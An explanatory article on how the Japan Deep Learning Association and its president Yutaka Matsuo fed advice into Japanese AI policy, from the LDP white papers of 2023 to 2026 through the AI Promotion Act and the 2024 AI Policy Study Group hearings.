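# The Japan Deep Learning Association's policy proposals to the Japanese government

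## What the association is and how its advice reaches the government

The Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA, 日本ディープラーニング協会) is a Tokyo-based industry body of companies, researchers and supporting members. Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data; chatbots and image generators use it. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, has been JDLA's president since its founding in June 2017. The association aims to spread deep learning through Japanese industry, and its tasks include making recommendations to public institutions.

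From 2023 on, its officers had many chances to make such recommendations. Matsuo spoke to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and chaired the expert councils that advised the cabinet on AI. JDLA's executive director sat on the group that considered whether Japan needed an AI law, which Japan passed in 2025. The association's influence on the law is harder to judge than these posts suggest, because most of the people involved sat on the councils as professors or company heads.

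### Members, examinations and interests

Deep-learning start-ups debated for about a year before they set up the association. Their reasons appear in JDLA's *AIがもたらす社会と人材育成について* (2018), slides for a meeting with a minister that December. JDLA wrote that deep learning was the kind of technology that arrives once in several decades, and that Japan had lost on the internet and did not want to lose again. The founders also worried that the word "AI" could cover anything, and that bad products would drive out good ones unless somebody vouched for good work. They therefore wanted to certify people who had mastered deep learning.

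JDLA's "first and most important activity is to carry out tests", according to the chairman's message on its website. It has two main tests. The G test (G検定) checks whether business staff know the basics. Anyone can take it at home, and in 2024 it cost ¥13,200, or ¥5,500 for students. The E qualification (E資格) is for engineers and cost ¥33,000, or ¥22,000 for students. Candidates for the E qualification must first complete a JDLA-accredited course. Outside schools and companies sell these courses at their own prices, and JDLA (2018) counted seven providers.

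The exam business has grown quickly. In December 2017, 1,448 people sat the first G test. By July 2024 the total had reached 121,123, with another 10,915 for the E qualification, according to *AI時代に求められる人材育成*, a talk on AI training by JDLA's executive director, Ryutaro Okada (2024). His yearly totals imply 23,359 candidates for the G test in 2023. At 2024 list prices, that many candidates would pay between ¥128 million if all were students and ¥308 million if none were.

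Membership grew too. The later figures below come from JDLA's introduction of itself in *構成員提出資料* (2024), a Japanese Cabinet Office collection of papers from members of a government study group.

| Class of member | Who belongs | December 2018 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Companies whose core business is deep learning | 19 | 45 |
| Expert | Individuals, mostly academics | 12 | 20 |
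| Supporting | Other companies that back the association | 15 | 50 |
| Administrative | Local governments and education boards | none listed | 25 |

JDLA therefore benefits when more companies adopt AI. It gets more exam candidates and members, and the firms on its board, which include the chip maker NVIDIA and OpenAI's Japanese subsidiary, get more customers. A law that slowed adoption would hurt JDLA and these firms. The association's requests for few new rules and more training suit its own business, though that does not make its officers' arguments right or wrong. Some regulation would also benefit JDLA. For example, a rule requiring companies to employ trained staff would lead more people to take its exams.

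### From party paper to law

In the case of AI, advice travelled through five stages, and no stage obliged the next one to follow it.

The route began in the ruling party, the LDP, which has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955. Its committees often work out a position before the cabinet does. The LDP set up the Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs (the LDP project team), which then wrote an AI white paper in April 2023 calling for a new national AI strategy. Such a white paper is a non-binding proposal from the party to the government.

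The AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議) first met on 11 May 2023, for forty minutes at the prime minister's office. The minutes, the Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), record that eight outside experts attended as members, along with Prime Minister Fumio Kishida and several ministers. Matsuo, who chaired the meeting, said he wanted to sort out the issues and make them the scope of later discussion. An adviser to the prime minister then explained the main issues, and the members commented on them. The members were therefore responding to the government's list, and a point one of them raised may already have been on it.

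The fourth stage is cabinet policy. Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議が初会合 岸田首相「可能性とリスクに対応」* (2023) reported that Kishida told officials to speed up their work so that it could feed into the *honebuto*, the cabinet's yearly guidelines on economic and fiscal management, due that June, and the Integrated Innovation Strategy, the yearly plan for science and technology. These documents guide the ministries and their budgets, which a party paper cannot do. The Council published a provisional summary of the issues on 26 May, fifteen days after it first met. Expert councils had helped shape government AI policy before generative AI arrived. The Washington think tank CSIS (2025) lists national AI strategies from 2017, 2019 and 2022, each produced by a different council.

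On 2 August 2024, the AI Policy Study Group (AI制度研究会) met jointly with the Council and began studying whether Japan needed an AI law. The two bodies published their Interim Report in February 2025. The Diet, Japan's parliament, then passed the AI Promotion Act, a law to promote the research, development and use of AI-related technology. The act came into force on 4 June 2025, according to Nakayama (2025), *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題*.

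Advisers still had a role after the Act passed, because it left much of the detail to a Basic Plan and to guidelines. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回）議事概要* (2025), record a new expert panel's discussion of outlines of both on 4 November 2025. Ministries described their programmes, and Matsuo, again the chair, presented the points for debate and proposed six working groups. Nobody objected to the proposal. A senior Cabinet Office official replied that the plan was still an outline and that his office was willing to change it in response to members' comments. The chair has real influence over the agenda, but officials still write the text.

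### Who held which seat

Four people link JDLA to these bodies. The table gives the dates for which records confirm each role.

| Person | Role in JDLA | Government seat | Date of seat | Affiliation on the roster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yutaka Matsuo | President since 2017 | AI Strategy Council, chair | From May 2023 | University of Tokyo |
| | | AI Policy Study Group, chair | From August 2024 | University of Tokyo |
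| | | 2025 expert panel, chair | November 2025 | University of Tokyo |
| Ryutaro Okada | Executive director (July 2024) | AI Policy Study Group, member | From August 2024 | JDLA |
| Arisa Ema | Director (2018, 2021, 2022) | AI Strategy Council, member | From May 2023 | University of Tokyo |
| | | 2025 expert panel, member | November 2025 | University of Tokyo |
| Yosuke Okada | Director and chair of a JDLA study group (2022–23) | 2025 expert panel, member | November 2025 | ABEJA |

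The Council's first roster, the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議 構成員名簿*, lists only university posts for Matsuo and Ema. JDLA's name appears only in the Study Group's roster, *ＡＩ制度研究会 構成員名簿*, next to Ryutaro Okada. What he submitted to the Study Group in 2024 therefore counts as the association's position, but what Matsuo or Ema said at the Council counts only if they said they were speaking for JDLA.

Matsuo has also been an outside director of SoftBank Group, a large investor in AI, since 2019. The career summary in *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開* (Matsuo, 2025) lists this position alongside his JDLA presidency.

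Ema studies the social side of AI. She chaired JDLA's public policy committee in 2018, and JDLA's *「AIガバナンスとその評価」研究会（第Ⅲ期）第1回開催報告* (2022) names her as a director that September. She probably stayed on the board during her time at the Council. JDLA's undated list of directors includes both her and the president of OpenAI Japan, and OpenAI opened its Tokyo office in April 2024, so the list cannot be older than that. The list also includes Yosuke Okada, chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, who chaired JDLA's study group on AI data and personal information from June 2021. The two Okadas are connected through ABEJA, which Ryutaro Okada co-founded in 2012.

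A third Okada, the lawyer Atsushi Okada (岡田淳) of the firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, sat on both the Council and the 2025 panel. He is not a JDLA director, though readers of the minutes can easily confuse him with the other two. Fumiko Kudo, a Study Group member from Osaka University, has a looser tie to JDLA. She was one of its expert members in 2018, according to JDLA (2018), but it is unclear whether she still was in 2024.

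People listed in the table held two of the Council's eight seats, two of the Study Group's fourteen and three of the panel's sixteen. Each body had one of them as its chair.

### The "AI Governance Ecosystem" reports

JDLA had developed a view on how to oversee AI before ChatGPT appeared. Its study group on "AI governance and its evaluation" started in July 2020 with Ema as chair. The group published reports in July 2021 and July 2022, and a third, on putting governance into practice, in July 2023. These reports count as the association's own position, unlike remarks by participants at the group's meetings. Under the rules in JDLA's *研究会のご案内* (2020), the chair submits a final report to the board, and the secretariat publishes it once the board has approved it.

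JDLA's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #1(PhaseⅡ)* (2021) summarises a September 2021 meeting at which Ema explained the reasoning behind the first report. She started with the structure of Japanese industry, where many companies sell to other businesses that then serve consumers (B2B2C), unlike the big platform companies, which sell directly to consumers. One firm may develop a model, another build it into a product and a third run the service.

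The length of that chain causes several problems. After an accident, it may be impossible to trace the cause or to tell the user clearly who is responsible. Developers and users may not know each other's concerns. An AI system that keeps learning can also change after its maker delivers it. Ema concluded that no single company could manage and evaluate such a system alone. She and the group's vice-chair, Takashi Matsumoto of the Deloitte Tohmatsu group, also pursued the argument in academic work. *日本の産業構造を踏まえたAIの公平性に関する企業の役割の考察* (Harashima, Ema and colleagues, 2022) examines what each company in such a chain should do about fairness.

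JDLA proposed spreading oversight across many actors, which it called an "AI governance ecosystem". The first version of its diagram of the ecosystem, in JDLA's *Histories*, dates from April 2021. It shows the company that provides the AI service surrounded by standards and certification bodies, auditors, insurers, accident investigators, and bodies that protect consumers or write laws, ethics guidelines and model contracts. Their roles change over the life of the service. During development, the company needs data and information from outside. Once the service is running, somebody has to monitor it and help its users. When something goes wrong, whistleblowers, third parties and insurers become involved. JDLA's *Our Work* summarises the first report in three recommendations: build the ecosystem, take industrial structure into account when making AI reliable, and publicise practical examples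 of Japan's particular problems.

Hard law means binding rules backed by sanctions, and soft law means guidance that companies follow voluntarily. Light-touch governance relies on existing laws and soft law, and adds new binding rules only where these fall short. Habuka (2025), in *Japan Shifting AI Strategy*, described the government's approach at the time of the Interim Report as "light touch". The ecosystem idea is consistent with this approach. According to JDLA's *「AIガバナンスとその評価」研究会（第Ⅱ期）第1回開催報告* (2021), Ema argued that each industry should take the lead in setting minimum rules that protect fairness and safety without over-regulating. She said some problems did not fit existing law, auditing or insurance, and left open whether they called for new laws.

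The government already held similar views. In a report of 9 July 2021, an expert group at the economy ministry wanted AI governance that would avoid "hindering innovation" (METI, 2021). JDLA's first report is dated 21 July, only twelve days later, so the similarity is better evidence of a shared outlook than of one side having persuaded the other. Any later policy that favours soft law may likewise reflect that shared outlook rather than JDLA's influence.

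The second report updated the diagram and tried it out on personnel management technology, using a survey and interviews with companies. JDLA's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #8* (2022) records that participants at the meeting on the report pointed out that auditors had no guideline for examining AI systems and did not know how far they could go into questions of quality or ethics. One suggestion was to audit how developers identify and rate risks, but not the ethical judgement itself.

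A more basic weakness is that working with auditors, insurers and certifiers costs money, so a company that skips it can undercut one that does not. In 2021, Ema proposed a certificate to reassure users about companies with good governance. Participants replied that in a long supply chain it was hard to see who should provide the incentive, and warned against using the ecosystem to push responsibility onto others. The problem was still open in November 2025, when Ema told the expert panel that the key to making soft law effective was to reward well-governed companies, much as ESG investors favour firms with good environmental and social records.

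## What its president told the ruling party in 2023, and what the party wrote

Yutaka Matsuo spoke to the LDP project team on 17 February 2023, eleven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The team heard from eleven outside experts and organisations in February and March, and quoted Matsuo near the start of its April white paper.

The slides Matsuo showed the team were very probably his *AIの進化と日本の戦略* (2023) ("The evolution of AI and Japan's strategy"). They do not name an audience, but they bear the date of the hearing, and one of their sentences appears almost word for word in the white paper.

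### Three strategies for Japan

Most of the thirty slides explain the technology. Matsuo called the scaling law "extremely important". Under this law, a language model keeps getting more accurate as its builders add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model on which ChatGPT was based, had 175 billion parameters and cost between several hundred million and several billion yen to train. Google, DeepMind and Meta had since built models as large or larger, and he described the competition as a war of scale.

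He thought ChatGPT had succeeded partly for social reasons. Human raters had taught it to avoid abusive answers, so the public could use it without causing a scandal, and users then found applications that surprised even researchers. Because so many people now believed the technology would change the world, he argued, it would attract money and talent. "The die is cast," he wrote. He thought the new era gave Japan a chance to win, but the fight would be hard and the country had to hurry. He proposed three strategies.

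The first was to develop large language models in Japan. Matsuo said that several tens of billions of yen would pay for something comparable to ChatGPT, although rivals would move further ahead in the meantime. He considered this a low price for entering the competition, given the likely impact, and warned that there was little time to act. The cost is roughly ten times the upper end of his figure for training GPT-3, but he gave no breakdown of it and did not say in the slides who should pay. His own scaling argument also suggests that richer rivals would stay ahead, so the spending would not guarantee that Japan caught up.

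Second, Japan should encourage companies to build services on models such as ChatGPT through an API, a connection that lets outside software use the model. He expected many specialised applications adapted to Japan. Because these would serve the domestic market, he saw growth here as the minimum the country should achieve. But Japanese firms would have to keep paying fees to the model's owner, as app developers do to Apple.

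The third strategy was to promote the use of AI. Many Japanese organisations had been slow to digitise their work, and Matsuo thought software that takes instructions in ordinary language might change this. He compared this to African countries adopting mobile phones without first installing landlines.

Matsuo made these proposals, and there is no evidence that JDLA adopted them. Every slide carries the name of his University of Tokyo laboratory. The slides mention his JDLA presidency only in his career summary, alongside his SoftBank directorship, his posts in academic societies and his seats on government panels. He used nearly the same summary in *生成AIの進展と活用可能性* (2023), his slides for a talk that December, so the mention of JDLA is part of his standard biography. The white paper lists him only as a professor. His slides for the party do not mention the "AI governance ecosystem", the only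 policy position that JDLA's board had approved for publication by then.

JDLA may well have agreed with him, since all three strategies would bring its members business. SoftBank also stood to gain. One of its companies presented its work on AI models to the project team that November.

### The white paper's five chapters

The LDP project team's draft *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), dated 30 March, contains the reasoning behind the white paper. The team's summary, *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), contains the published version of the recommendations, which has the same thirty points with small changes of wording. The table sets these points beside Matsuo's slides.

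| Chapter | Main requests to the government | Nearest point in Matsuo's slides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A new national strategy | Write a new AI strategy; name a body to lead AI policy | Japan must hurry; neither request appears |
| 2. Developing AI in Japan | Build on foreign models; keep investing in domestic ones; supply data and computing power | First and second strategies |
| 3. Use in government | Start quick pilot projects; set up a support team; back "smart cities" | Third strategy, without any mention of government |
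| 4. Use in companies | Encourage start-ups; move small firms to the cloud; support retraining | Second and third strategies |
| 5. Regulation | Consider laws for grave risks; speed up deregulation; write guidelines on copyright and schools | No proposal |

Chapter 2 overlaps most with what Matsuo told the party, but its priorities are in a different order. Matsuo listed Japanese models first, while the project team wanted companies and researchers to gain experience by starting from foreign models or working with their makers. Many of the experts it consulted agreed that Japan could not easily build a competitive model in the short term from domestic resources alone. The team still asked the government to keep investing in basic capability "in parallel", partly to train young researchers. It cited American and British plans to spend about ¥340 billion and ¥145 billion on computing and data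 for AI, but named no sum for Japan.

In the same chapter, the team made requests that are not in Matsuo's slides. It wanted the government to open public records for training AI, increase the share of Japanese material in training data, and expand computing facilities that companies and researchers could share. These requests are compatible with his first strategy, since a large model needs all of this, but the team had a more direct source in a session on data and computing power that it held on 14 March with Hiroaki Kitano of Sony's computer science laboratory and Toru Nishikawa of the AI company Preferred Networks.

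The party was more specific than Matsuo about how AI should be used. It wanted the state to be an early customer, using AI to draft ministers' answers for parliament and check application forms for mistakes. It also cited figures showing that about 21% of Japanese firms had adopted AI, compared with 44% in the United States. The party was less optimistic about digitisation than Matsuo, who had hoped that AI would let Japan skip a stage of it. Its team called moving IT systems to the cloud a precondition for small firms to benefit from AI, which implies that they cannot skip that stage.

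### The sentence the party quoted

Matsuo's influence on the white paper is clearest in a forecast it took from his slide on what language models might do. At the top of the slide, he wrote that nearly all existing white-collar work was highly likely to be affected. The project team printed this sentence with only trivial changes to spelling and grammar. A footnote in the draft attributes it to "Yutaka Matsuo, professor, University of Tokyo" and gives the date of the hearing.

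Matsuo gave reasons for the forecast on the slide. Search engines might disappear, because people would rather get an answer than a list of pages to read. People would stop typing everything themselves in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Developers could train specialised versions of ChatGPT to comment on legal, accounting or medical questions. At the bottom of the slide, he restated the forecast more cautiously, saying that there would probably be "some kind of" effect on nearly all white-collar jobs, with changes close to home in perhaps two or three years. Neither version includes a prediction of how many jobs would be lost. The forecast is weaker than it sounds, because even a small change in how an office worker writes e-mails would count as an effect.

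The party left out the reasons and the more cautious version. It made the sentence the first of three expert quotations in chapter 1, followed by quotations from Kazuto Ataka, a professor at Keio University, and Kitano, who compared the moment to the invention of the combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet. The three quotations support the argument that AI had entered a new era and that Japan needed a new national strategy.

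The party used a memorable line from Matsuo's hearing in its opening, but no particular recommendation depends on it. The closest in subject is in chapter 4, where the team asked for an urgent survey of how such models would affect Japanese industries. The team supported that request with recent research, which it said found that the effects differed greatly between occupations.

In July 2024, JDLA's executive director, Ryutaro Okada (2024), showed an audience in Ehime the page of quotations from the party's white paper to show that a new era had begun. The page included the quotation from Matsuo, JDLA's own president.

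### Regulation and the other witnesses

Matsuo's three strategies did not cover regulation, the subject of the white paper's Chapter 5. He mentioned that public schools in New York and Seattle had banned ChatGPT for homework, that a machine-learning conference had banned papers written with it, and that some schools were using it as a teaching tool. He made no proposal for Japan, but the white paper asked for guidance on whether pupils could use such models.

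The chapter also covers regulation. The project team noted that Japan had relied on soft law since 2019, while the EU and the United States were discussing binding rules. It expected AI products to cross borders increasingly often, and argued that the risks of choosing a completely different system from the West's would eventually outweigh the benefits. It therefore asked the government to examine measures, including legislation, against serious human rights violations, threats to national security and interference in democratic processes. It also wanted faster procedures for companies seeking exemptions from existing rules.

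Other witnesses had also spoken on these subjects. The lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe spoke at the first session, which covered AI policy in Japan and abroad. An association of companies that make AI tools for reviewing contracts spoke at a session on regulation, and the co-founder of Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, spoke on risk and governance. Sanbe also belonged to the five-person working group that helped with the drafting. The other members were three lawyers, including Atsushi Okada, and a McKinsey consultant.

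JDLA does not appear on the list of witnesses or the working group's list. Matsuo may have discussed regulation when he answered questions, but the documents do not record it.

### The template of May 2023

On 1 May 2023, JDLA published its own document on generative AI, a template of usage rules (生成AIの利用ガイドライン). According to the announcement, excerpted on the bookmarking site はてなブックマーク, JDLA wanted to help organisations introduce generative AI smoothly. Anyone could download the template for free and adapt it. In a foreword, Matsuo wrote that many organisations had begun to try such tools and hoped to raise productivity. JDLA released a revised version in October.

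The Japan Users Association of Information Systems (JUAS), an IT users' group, later based its own template on this one. According to JUAS's *生成AIガイドラインに新解釈を加える* (2025), the JUAS version tells employees what to watch for when they enter copyrighted text, trade secrets or personal data into an AI tool. It also warns that the output may be false or biased, and that copyright may not protect it.

The JUAS group also objected to text that only listed prohibitions, hard-to-read legal wording, and a discussion of risk that focused too much on copyright. It wanted an explanation of what generative AI is and examples of how to use it.

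According to JUAS, many companies consult the template, and Chiba Prefecture and Sophia University cite it in their own guidelines. JUAS does not say how many companies consult it, and an organisation that cites the template may have copied very little of it.

The template was soft law in practice, but JDLA did not address it to the government or ask any ministry to spend money, change a law or issue guidance. It appeared within weeks of the white paper, which had called for guidelines "if necessary" on AI governance in companies, but nothing in either document connects the two. The template shows that JDLA could act on governance without going through the state.

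### No formal JDLA statement from 2023

A web search found no formal JDLA recommendation to the party or the government from 2023, though the association may have sent one without publishing it. Ryutaro Okada's slide on JDLA's generative AI work, from a 2024 talk, didn't mention one either. It showed only the template and "The shock of generative AI", a public online event held on 9 March 2023.

Other industry bodies did publish their views. The software industry group BSA (2023) issued formal recommendations on the white paper on 5 May, welcoming the call for a new strategy and supporting Japan's preference for voluntary action by industry. On 25 May, it spoke to the project team about regulation. In December, the electronics industry association JEITA revised its recommendations in *SDGs ・ Society5.0 実現のための人工知能の社会実装に向けて* (2023), urging active use of AI and better public understanding of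 its risks.

JDLA may have seen little need for a statement of its own. Its president already had access to the party, and from May he chaired the government's AI Strategy Council. Several companies with ties to JDLA's board also spoke to the project team directly, including SoftBank, NVIDIA and ABEJA, according to the team's list of sessions from April 2023 to March 2024.

### The papers of 2024 and 2026

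That list is in the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略*, published on 11 April 2024. The project team now wanted Japan to become "the world's most AI-friendly country". It welcomed the fact that several Japanese companies and research institutes had built their own language models in the past year, and it asked for more support for domestic development. This position was closer to Matsuo's first strategy than the 2023 paper was.

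In 2023 the team had asked the government to consider legislation. It now wanted regulation to rest on voluntary guidelines, with minimal binding rules for AI models that pose extremely large risks. It pointed to a draft law by members of its working group.

Matsuo spoke to the team twice before this paper. On 28 November 2023 he spoke about how Japan could win internationally, and on 7 March 2024 he appeared with the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a session on government policy for advanced AI systems. His 2023 slides had not covered that subject, but the list gives only the session's title. The working group had already presented its draft law by then, so nothing he said at the session can have prompted the draft.

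JDLA is again absent, although the team did hear from industry associations. One of them, the AI Governance Association, spoke in February 2024 on the same subject that JDLA's study group had worked on since 2020.

By 2026 the party's proposals addressed AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human direction. The LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), which a party subcommittee published on 19 May, warned against reducing national strategy to owning a Japanese general-purpose model. It favoured "AI sovereignty", which means keeping control where dependence would be dangerous, as in defence and infrastructure, and using the best foreign technology elsewhere. It treated domestic production as a means to that sovereignty.

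The subcommittee still backed a government project to build a model for robots and other machines. The project's 2026 budget of ¥387.3 billion is many times Matsuo's 2023 estimate for a model comparable to ChatGPT, though the two figures cover different kinds of system.

The 2026 paper also relied less on voluntary compliance. It asked the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for bad-faith companies that ignore the office's requests under the AI Promotion Act, and argued that lawmakers should stop waiting for a serious accident before starting work on new rules.

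Matsuo spoke to the subcommittee on 25 February 2026, in a session on Japan's overall AI strategy. The paper again lists him as a University of Tokyo professor. JDLA does not appear among the speakers or in the working group.

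## What the association told the government about an AI law

By the summer of 2024, Japan had guidelines for AI companies but no law aimed at large or high-risk AI systems. At the AI Policy Study Group's first meeting on 2 August, the science and technology minister, Sanae Takaichi, said Japan now had to examine whether it needed legislation. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), Prime Minister Kishida gave the members four principles: any rules should manage risk while promoting innovation, adapt to fast changes in technology, follow international norms, and cover the government's own purchase and use of AI.

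In May, the government's AI Strategy Team (2024) had described two doubts about voluntary rules in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について*: companies might not reduce the risks enough by themselves, and healthy competition might require regulation. But a law would cost companies money and might discourage them from using AI, and Japan would struggle to enforce it against foreign developers online. The team thought voluntary rules were right for low-risk developers, many of them start-ups or researchers. It left open whether developers of large general-purpose models needed binding rules.

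Five of the Study Group's fourteen members came from industry. Three of them represented industry bodies, including Ryutaro Okada for JDLA, and the other two worked for Fujitsu and the telecoms company NTT. The remaining members were five academics, two practising lawyers, the head of the government's AI Safety Institute, and one person from a consumer organisation, so no member came from news or publishing.

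### The draft law for advanced models

The strongest proposal for binding rules came from inside the ruling party. In February 2024 five members of the LDP project team's working group published an outline of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI", *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024). Two of them, the lawyer Keiji Tonomura and the law professor Naoto Ikegai, soon joined the government's Study Group. A third, the lawyer Atsushi Okada, was already on the government's AI Strategy Council.

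The association gave two scenarios to show why guidelines might not be enough. In one, a company from a country outside the international agreements on AI offers a powerful model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about its training data or security. In the other, something goes wrong with an American model. The developer deals first with the American and European authorities, because they have legal powers over it, and Japan finds out later and in less detail.

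Under the draft, the government would designate developers of models above a certain size or with certain purposes. These companies would have seven duties:

- test AI for especially risky fields, both in-house and with outsiders;
- share information about risks with other companies and the government;
- protect unpublished model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft;
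- have third parties look for weaknesses and report them;
- tell users when they are dealing with generative AI;
- publish what a model can and cannot do;
- support research on AI's risks to society.

The list comes from promises that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. It omits only their promise to develop AI to help address society's greatest challenges.

Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024) describes "co-regulation" as a system in which the government defines what companies must do and the private sector works out how. For example, the law might require a developer to test its model, while an industry body decided how often and how thoroughly. The developer would report regularly to the government or a body such as the AI Safety Institute. The government would review the report,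 consult other interested parties, publish its findings and ask for corrections where necessary. If a company broke the rules or had a serious incident, officials could demand information or inspect its premises. Fines and criminal penalties would back these powers.

Japan already regulated large online platforms in a similar way. But the draft left the hardest details open, including the size of the fines, how to measure a model, and whether the law would cover every model used in Japan.

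JDLA had reason to take a position on an AI law. One of its directors heads OpenAI in Japan, and Reuters' *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports* named OpenAI as an example of the developers that the party's rules would cover. An industry body might also help write the standards under co-regulation.

### Okada's two slides

JDLA's submission for the August meeting consisted of two slides under Okada's name. Neither mentions an AI law.

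On the first slide, Okada said JDLA aims to make Japanese industry more competitive through deep learning. He then listed five kinds of work: training people, promoting the use of AI, making proposals to society, improving public understanding and working with partners abroad. He did not say what the proposals were.

The second slide shows how JDLA was building an "ecosystem" for putting AI to use. It has eight parts:

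- attracting interest through talks and joint projects with the government;
- training people through examinations and courses;
- creating places to learn and practise;
- running a community with study meetings and hackathons;
- publicising examples through books and awards;
- helping businesses to start through contests;
- publishing news about AI;
- working on standards through study groups.

Okada wrote that the goal was a society in which people and companies use AI on their own initiative. The auditors, insurers and accident investigators from JDLA's earlier "AI governance ecosystem" do not appear on the slide.

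The next slide in the same file does concern a safeguard, but it came from Susumu Hirano, a professor at Chuo University, not from JDLA. It quotes a principle from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to contest the result. The file's outline lists the slide under Hirano, though the slide itself carries no name and could easily be mistaken for Okada's.

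Like Okada, Akiko Murakami, head of the AI Safety Institute, used her submission to introduce her organisation, in two slides. Fumiko Kudo of Osaka University sent a page of arguments, as Okada could have done. She wanted the group to check whether existing law protected basic rights and due process, and to leave technical details to ordinances and standards so that a law would not quickly go out of date.

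### What the minutes record

Okada attended at least six of the group's seven meetings and may well have spoken about regulation at them. But in the minutes of the three joint meetings with the Council and the two September hearings, the Cabinet Office named no member beside their remarks except Matsuo, the chair, so no remark in these minutes can be attributed to Okada or JDLA. Even a request for more training, JDLA's main business, can't be assumed to be Okada's, because a member who spoke up for consumers in December also asked for it.

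Matsuo asked the members to approve the draft Interim Report on 26 December 2024 and the final version on 4 February 2025. Okada was present both times, and nobody objected. The member from the consumer organisation was also present both times, so approval is a poor guide to what any one member wanted.

The group and the Council heard from fifteen researchers, companies and other parties, according to their summary of the Interim Report. Unlike the members, these witnesses are named in the minutes. The table gives the positions of seven companies, as recorded in the Cabinet Office's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) and *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024).

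| Company | What it wanted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| ABEJA | Rules for particular uses of AI, with soft law and existing law | Nobody agrees on how to judge large models |
| Preferred Networks | New law only where market pressure fails | Companies already fear for their reputations |
| Google | Existing law, with new rules only for gaps | Risks depend on how people use a model |
| Microsoft | A duty to notify the government of very high-risk models | The government needs to monitor them |
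| Meta | No liability for model makers when others misuse a model | Each company should answer for its own part |
| NTT | Binding rules only after cases of harm | Preventive rules can hold back innovation |
| Sumitomo Mitsui Financial Group | Any new law to be consistent with other countries' laws | Differing rules are costly to follow |

Of the witnesses, ABEJA, which Okada co-founded, is the closest to JDLA, but its lawyer, Naohiro Furukawa, spoke for the company. He told the group on 10 September that regulating large generative models would hinder innovation and that many disclosure rules produced information that was useful to no one. He also wanted the government to help publish examples of how companies assess AI risks, because business customers were reluctant to let their suppliers publish them.

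In its submission, JDLA put innovation first but did not say whether regulation should be light-touch. Okada emphasized competitiveness and wider use, and he asked the government neither to avoid binding rules nor to adopt them. His reference to standards doesn't show which he preferred, because standards can support soft law or fill in the details of a strict law, as they do in the EU. He said nothing about who should be liable for harm, what developers should disclose, or whether people should be able to challenge an AI system's decision. The description "innovation-first and light-touch" fits ABEJA's position much better than JDLA's.

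### Matsuo as chair and in his own voice

Matsuo said more about regulation than JDLA did. At the August meeting he praised the government's record on AI and said that Japan had to balance risk and innovation. He also reported that some Council members wanted legal measures before it was too late, even if they started small. In December he presented the draft report. He said that Japan should avoid excessive regulation, but that the state should investigate malicious cases and find out what the main AI companies were doing, and that the government should prepare a bill quickly. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), he said afterwards that he had been struck by the idea that the plan went beyond a simple choice between hard and soft law. As chair, he was largely presenting what the members had agreed.

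Matsuo spoke more freely in *Is AI a Friend or Foe of Humans?*, an April 2024 roundtable published by the Japan Economic Foundation. He took part as a professor and the Council's chair. He thought the EU had chosen strong regulation and the United States had chosen innovation, while Japan and Britain were balancing the two. He was very positive about Japan's approach.

He complained that existing law was uncertain. He asked whether a language model that a company trains on personal information itself counts as personal information. Lawyers could only say that it might, so the employee in charge would do nothing rather than take the blame. A similar worry had come up about whether Singapore's copyright law applied to AI training on a server there, although he saw almost no real risk. He wanted the government to arrange precedents and expert opinions that staff could rely on. Guidance could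 provide this clarity without a new statute. JDLA later addressed personal data in its own opinion.

### The case for consumers

Most of the companies at the hearings wanted little new regulation, but the public was more supportive of it. In a 2023 KPMG survey cited in the government's summary of its AI bill, 77% of Japanese respondents said that AI needed regulation, and only 13% thought current laws were enough for it to be used safely.

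In August a member described frequent complaints about investment scams that used AI in social media advertisements and about fake websites that shoppers had not recognized as fake, and asked for remedies for victims. In December a member added that biased or mistaken AI could mislead consumers, and that targeted advertising could steer their purchases without their knowledge. The member argued that consumers' interests had to come first in cases of fraud, and that this required strict legal regulation.

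Other members replied that people could commit fraud and spread false information without AI, and that laws on personal information and the use of someone's likeness might already cover faked voices and pictures. One member thought that a rule covering every AI system that could write a phishing e-mail would be far too broad. But members accepted that AI made such deception easier.

Kentaro Torisawa of the government research institute NICT told the group in *AIをめぐる法制度に関する一考察* (2024) that his institute estimated about a tenth of the calls for rescue posted on X after the Noto Peninsula earthquake were fake. He did not say on the slide that AI had written them, so the estimate is clearer evidence of the harm false posts can do than of any need for an AI law. Torisawa thought that only generative AI could deal with false information on the scale that generative AI could produce.

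The reply about existing law is a reasonable objection to a special offence of AI fraud, but it does not address the request for remedies. Even when the fraud is plainly illegal, a victim may be unable to find the fraudster or recover the money.

In another dispute, over hiring, a member said in December that employers were using AI to assess job applicants without good evidence that it was accurate, and that some systems claimed to read emotions from faces. The member doubted that Japanese employers gave rejected applicants the explanation and the right to challenge the decision set out in the OECD principle. The member said ministries should check whether employers were obeying current law, enforce it, and propose new rules if they found gaps.

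The AI Strategy Team had been less worried in May. It wrote that when companies used AI to screen video interviews, a person made the final check on applicants the system had rejected, and that discrimination law already applied. It described no plans to change the law because of AI. However, a human check protects applicants only if the person is willing and able to overrule the system, and an inspection could find out whether that is the case.

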